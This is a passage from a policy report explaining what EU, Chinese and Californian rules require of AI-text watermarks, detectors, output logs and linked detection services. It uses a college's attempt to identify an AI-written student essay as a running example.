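Knott and colleagues suggest that a teacher who gets a positive result should talk to the student and check whether they understand the work. The teacher can do this whichever model the student might have used, even if no detector flags the essay. But the conversation tests understanding, so a student who had studied the model's explanation of white boats could still pass.

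## What current law requires of logging and shared detection

The rules on AI-generated content in the European Union and California do not require providers to keep output logs. China's labeling rules require some logs, but mainly of who received a text. The EU requires providers to mark what their systems generate and offer a way to detect the mark. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also link their detectors by February 2027, which is the closest any of these rules comes to a shared registry.

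### Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to put a machine-readable mark in the output and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible given the cost and the state of the art.

The most detailed official interpretation of the Act is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It isn't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. According to the Guidelines, any company that offers an AI system in the EU under its own name is a provider, wherever it is based and even if the system is free. A company that sells a writing assistant built on OpenAI's model is therefore a provider.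 It can rely on OpenAI's watermark, but it remains responsible if the watermark doesn't meet the requirements.

The duty to mark AI-generated text began on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment adopted in July, gave systems already on the market until December 2. A chatbot launched in 2025 could lawfully produce an unmarked essay in October 2026, and text generated before August 2 never needs a mark. Colleges checking essays from fall 2026 can expect many AI-written ones to have no watermark.

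A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, such as a teacher who finds that a chatbot's provider offers no detector, can complain to the authorities.

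The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list logging among the techniques a provider might use. The Guidelines repeat the list and allow a provider to rely on a single technique if it meets all four requirements. The argument that a good log search is enough by itself looks weak, because logging does not put a mark in the text. The code of practice also rejects this argument.

### Logging under the Code of Practice

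The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (June 2026), contains the detailed rules. The Commission judged the Code adequate on July 8, and a board of representatives of the member states agreed the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing the Code gives a provider a recognized way to demonstrate compliance, though not conclusive proof. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The Commission expects it to compare its measures with the Code's and to answer more questions from regulators.

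The table shows what the Code asks of a signatory whose system writes text.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens | Mandatory |
| A free detector for the watermark | Mandatory |
| A link between the detector and other signatories' detectors by February 2, 2027 | Mandatory |
| A watermark at the level of the model | Encouraged, for companies that develop models |
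| An output log | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
| A classifier for text that has lost its mark | Optional |
| Storage of prompts | No general commitment |
| A search of several companies' logs | Not mentioned |

The first draft, from December 2025, asked for logging where necessary. The second draft followed on March 5, 2026, and Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* described it as a relaxation of the rules. In the final version, Sub-measure 1.1.3 says only that signatories "may" use logging or fingerprinting. (Fingerprinting here means storing a condensed code that can still identify a text after changes, like the compressed meaning hashes in a waterlog.)

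The change matters most when a watermark fails. Under the first draft, if paraphrasing removed a provider's watermark, a regulator could perhaps have asked why the provider had not also kept a log. The provider can now answer that the Code did not require one.

A signatory that keeps a log for detection may record only outputs. It must let users read the logging policy and control what it logs, how it stores the data and how long it keeps them. It must delete the logged outputs as soon as they have served their purpose, and must respect the confidentiality of journalists' sources.

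These limits protect people like Maria, who asked a chatbot for a letter about her chemotherapy, but they make a log much less useful to a teacher:

- Without prompts, an examiner can't tell whether the chatbot wrote an essay or only proofread it.
- A student who plans to cheat can switch logging off. In the imaginary college, provider A's log contained 360 essays from its chat app. If the students behind a quarter of them had opted out, 270 would be left, and the missing 90 would probably include many of the essays whose authors later denied using AI.
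- The Guidelines say that marking and detection concern how content came about, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A detection log could therefore link the boat essay to a chatbot but not to a student.

The provider may hold prompts and account details for other reasons, such as investigating abuse, but it would need a separate legal basis for using them to answer a teacher's query.

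The Code describes logging as a way for a provider to check whether its own system generated a piece of content. It doesn't forbid members of a shared registry from pooling their logs, but a central operator would have to give every user the same control over storage and deletion. A federated search would meet the conditions more easily, because each provider could apply its own users' choices.

### What the watermark has to do

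Plain text can't carry metadata, so an answer in a chat window needs only a watermark. A PDF or Word file also needs digitally signed metadata. If the student copies the boat essay out of such a file, the metadata stay in the file and only the watermark can identify the essay. Bontcheva and colleagues chose 200 tokens as the minimum length for requiring a watermark because current methods are at least basically reliable at that length, and they expect the minimum to fall. At about 400 tokens, the essay is long enough to need a watermark, but Maria's 100-word letter and a tweet are too short.

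The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must measure their error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, using their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. They must also make their marks robust to ordinary changes, such as paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, but again only as far as is technically feasible. Luan and colleagues found that paraphrasing substantially weakened every watermark they tested, so a signatory whose mark disappears from a reworded essay has probably not broken the Code. A log search could often find such an essay, which is a good reason for a provider to use the logging option even though nobody can make it.

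Rewording can also add a new mark. A company that offers an AI paraphrasing tool is a provider, and the European Commission lists paraphrasing that changes "style, structure and meaning" as an example of output that needs marking. The company might claim an exemption because its tool usually keeps the meaning, but that claim seems doubtful, since elsewhere the Guidelines treat a change in meaning, style or intent as enough to require marking. If the claim fails, the reworded boat essay should carry the paraphrasing company's watermark, and the teacher would need that company's detector to find it.

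Grammar correction and translation are exempt from the marking requirement. A chatbot that only corrects an essay doesn't have to mark the result, so the grammar exemption protects honest students in a way that an output log does not. The translation exemption creates a gap, because a student can ask for an essay in French and have another service translate it into English. The translation service doesn't have to add a mark, and the first service's mark may not survive the translation.

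#### Access to the detectors

Signatories must provide their detectors free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use, but it may not charge educational institutions, the media, fact-checkers or independent researchers. A college could therefore check every essay at no charge.

The Code lets a provider restrict its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text watermarks are less reliable than marks in images. Educational organizations qualify, but the Code does not list accused students, so a student might have to ask the college to repeat a check. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become standard.

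The student can at least verify what the college tested. On request, the detector must produce a digitally signed result that includes the time, the detector's identity and a hash of the submitted text. If the hash doesn't match the student's essay, the college tested a different version. The result must also state whether it is based on a watermark, metadata or another technique.

A publisher who submits a confidential manuscript for checking also gets some protection. The provider has to delete the text immediately after the check and may not use it to train models, although it may use some data for security or, with the user's agreement, to improve the service. The Code also encourages methods that let the searcher upload only a derivative of the text that doesn't reveal its meaning, as in the VOW system.

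### Linking the detectors by February 2027

For now, a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used has to try each watermarking system in turn, as the picture industry association CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* points out. Measure 3.4 of the Code gives signatories until February 2, 2027, to adopt at least one of four solutions:

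1. **Routed queries.** Detectors accept queries in a common, publicly available format. The teacher submits the essay once, and a shared tool forwards it to the relevant detectors and interprets their answers.
2. **A public signpost.** The text carries a second mark that anyone can read and that indicates which detector to use. The teacher's software reads the signpost and contacts only that detector.
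3. **A consortium's detector.** Several providers offer one detector that recognizes all their marks. Any other signatory must be able to join, including small companies.
4. **An equivalent.** A signatory can use another method that links the detectors about as well.

The choice affects how often the search wrongly flags human-written text. If the shared tool sends each essay to 30 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, at least one will flag about 26% of human-written essays. That figure is probably close for watermark tests with separate secret keys, because their errors should overlap less than those of log searches.

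A signpost largely avoids this problem because the teacher consults only one detector. But the student can read the signpost too, and can reword the essay until the signpost disappears. Someone could also copy a signpost into a human-written text, but the detector it points to should then fail to find the provider's own watermark. The Code requires all the solutions to include safeguards against misuse and to leave other watermarks intact.

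Providers may choose different solutions, so a teacher's software might have to read one company's signpost and send a routed query to another. The Code allows tools that do both.

#### Why this is not a registry of outputs

All four solutions connect detectors that look for a mark in the submitted text and do not search stored outputs. If the student rewords the boat essay until the watermark is gone, the linked detectors will find nothing, even if the provider still has the original answer in a log.

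The public registries mentioned in the Code would list detectors and explain how to connect to them. They would resemble the directory of watermarked models that Brookings proposed and would not contain users' texts.

A common query format could make a federated log search easier to build. A provider that kept a log could search it whenever a routed query arrived and return the result with that of the watermark test. The Code's rules on logging would allow this as a supplement, subject to the limits on what the log may contain. But no signatory has to offer it, and one that did would have to let users keep their texts out of the log.

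### Open-source systems and model weights

Open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50 even if they are free. The European Commission treats separate components, such as models, data and software tools, as outside the Article unless they are AI systems in themselves. The Article therefore covers a chat program that comes with a model, but not a file of model weights on a download site.

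The table applies the distinction to the boat essay. The fourth and fifth rows are the least certain, because the Guidelines don't discuss these cases directly.

| How the student got the essay | Who has to mark it |
|---|---|
| Provider A's chat app | A |
| A writing tool built on A's model | The tool's provider, which can rely on A's watermark |
| A chat service built on an open-weight model | The company that offers the service |
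| A host that sells only programming access to an open-weight model | Unclear, since the host may be supplying a model and not a system |
| A free desktop program that includes a model | Probably the program's publisher |
| Downloaded weights that the student runs with separate software | Probably nobody |

The student has no duty to label the essay in any of these cases. Companies and professionals who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty does not apply to purely personal use, and the Commission gives students who use AI to write their homework as one example. The college's rules on cheating still apply.

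The Commission encourages developers to build marks into their models, partly because this would make it easier for companies that use the models to comply. The Code encourages developers to supply a detector before they release a model. Both fall well short of Knott and colleagues' proposal to make a working detector a condition of release. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, already have to reduce that risk, and the Guidelines say that marking may be one of their measures where appropriate. This gives regulators some room to ask for a watermark in the weights of a very large model, but it doesn't cover the small models that run on laptops.

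Source code is exempt whatever model wrote it, so Cursor doesn't have to watermark the programs that its Kimi-based model writes.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's list of November 18, 2026, has 103 signatories for the part of the Code that covers marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much AI-written text the linked detectors will cover, because the list also includes Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and companies that sell detection tools.

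DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, which develop leading Chinese models, are not on the list of signatories, and neither is xAI. The computer maker Lenovo is the best-known Chinese company that has signed. Hugging Face and OpenRouter are also missing, although a download site or a gateway may not count as a provider of an AI system.

Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. If DeepSeek offers its chat app in the EU, it has to mark the app's output and make the mark detectable. But the February 2027 deadline comes from the Code, so DeepSeek would only have to meet the Act's vaguer requirement of interoperability. A teacher who uses the linked detectors therefore needs to know which companies they cover, because a negative result is not evidence about whether a text came from DeepSeek or Grok, xAI's chatbot.

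The Commission planned to launch two task forces in September 2026, in which signatories would share good practice and help improve the technology. Neither seems to have published results by early December. With two months left, it is unclear which of the four solutions most providers will choose for text.

### China's labels and logs

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. Chatbots and writing services must generally add a visible label to the text they generate. Files must also carry hidden metadata that identify the provider and give the content a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so a student who deletes the visible label and copies the text into a new document may remove every trace of its source.

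The log-keeping clause applies only when a provider supplies text without the visible label at a user's request. The provider may do this if the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labeling, and it must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content.

Such a log could help identify the person behind an unlabeled text, which an EU detection log is not supposed to do. But the clause doesn't expressly require a copy of the text, so the log may contain nothing to compare with the boat essay. Earlier Chinese rules on synthetic media also require providers to keep logs in line with other laws, and many services may well store more than the labeling rules demand. Neither set of rules gives teachers or journalists a right to search the logs.

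The Measures apply to online services in China, so they don't cover a Chinese model that a student in Europe runs on a laptop.

### California's detection tools

The California AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, as Luan and colleagues note. It does not cover text. The Act applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2, 2026, the day Article 50 took effect.

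Unlike Article 50, the same amendment places a duty on the sites that distribute open-weight models. From January 1, 2027, a website that offers generative AI systems or their weights for download may not knowingly supply one that fails to put the required disclosures in its output. This applies even if the developer is in another country. But the disclosures are for images, video and audio, so the site can still offer a model that only writes text.

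The Code requires signatories to make their detectors available in the EU, but not elsewhere. A teacher in California may still benefit from the European rules if a provider opens its text detector worldwide.
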